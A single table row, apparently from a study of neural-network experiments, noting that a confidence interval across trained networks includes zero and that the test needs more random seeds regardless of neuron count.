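| The interval over networks includes zero | The test needs more seeds, however many neurons it covers |
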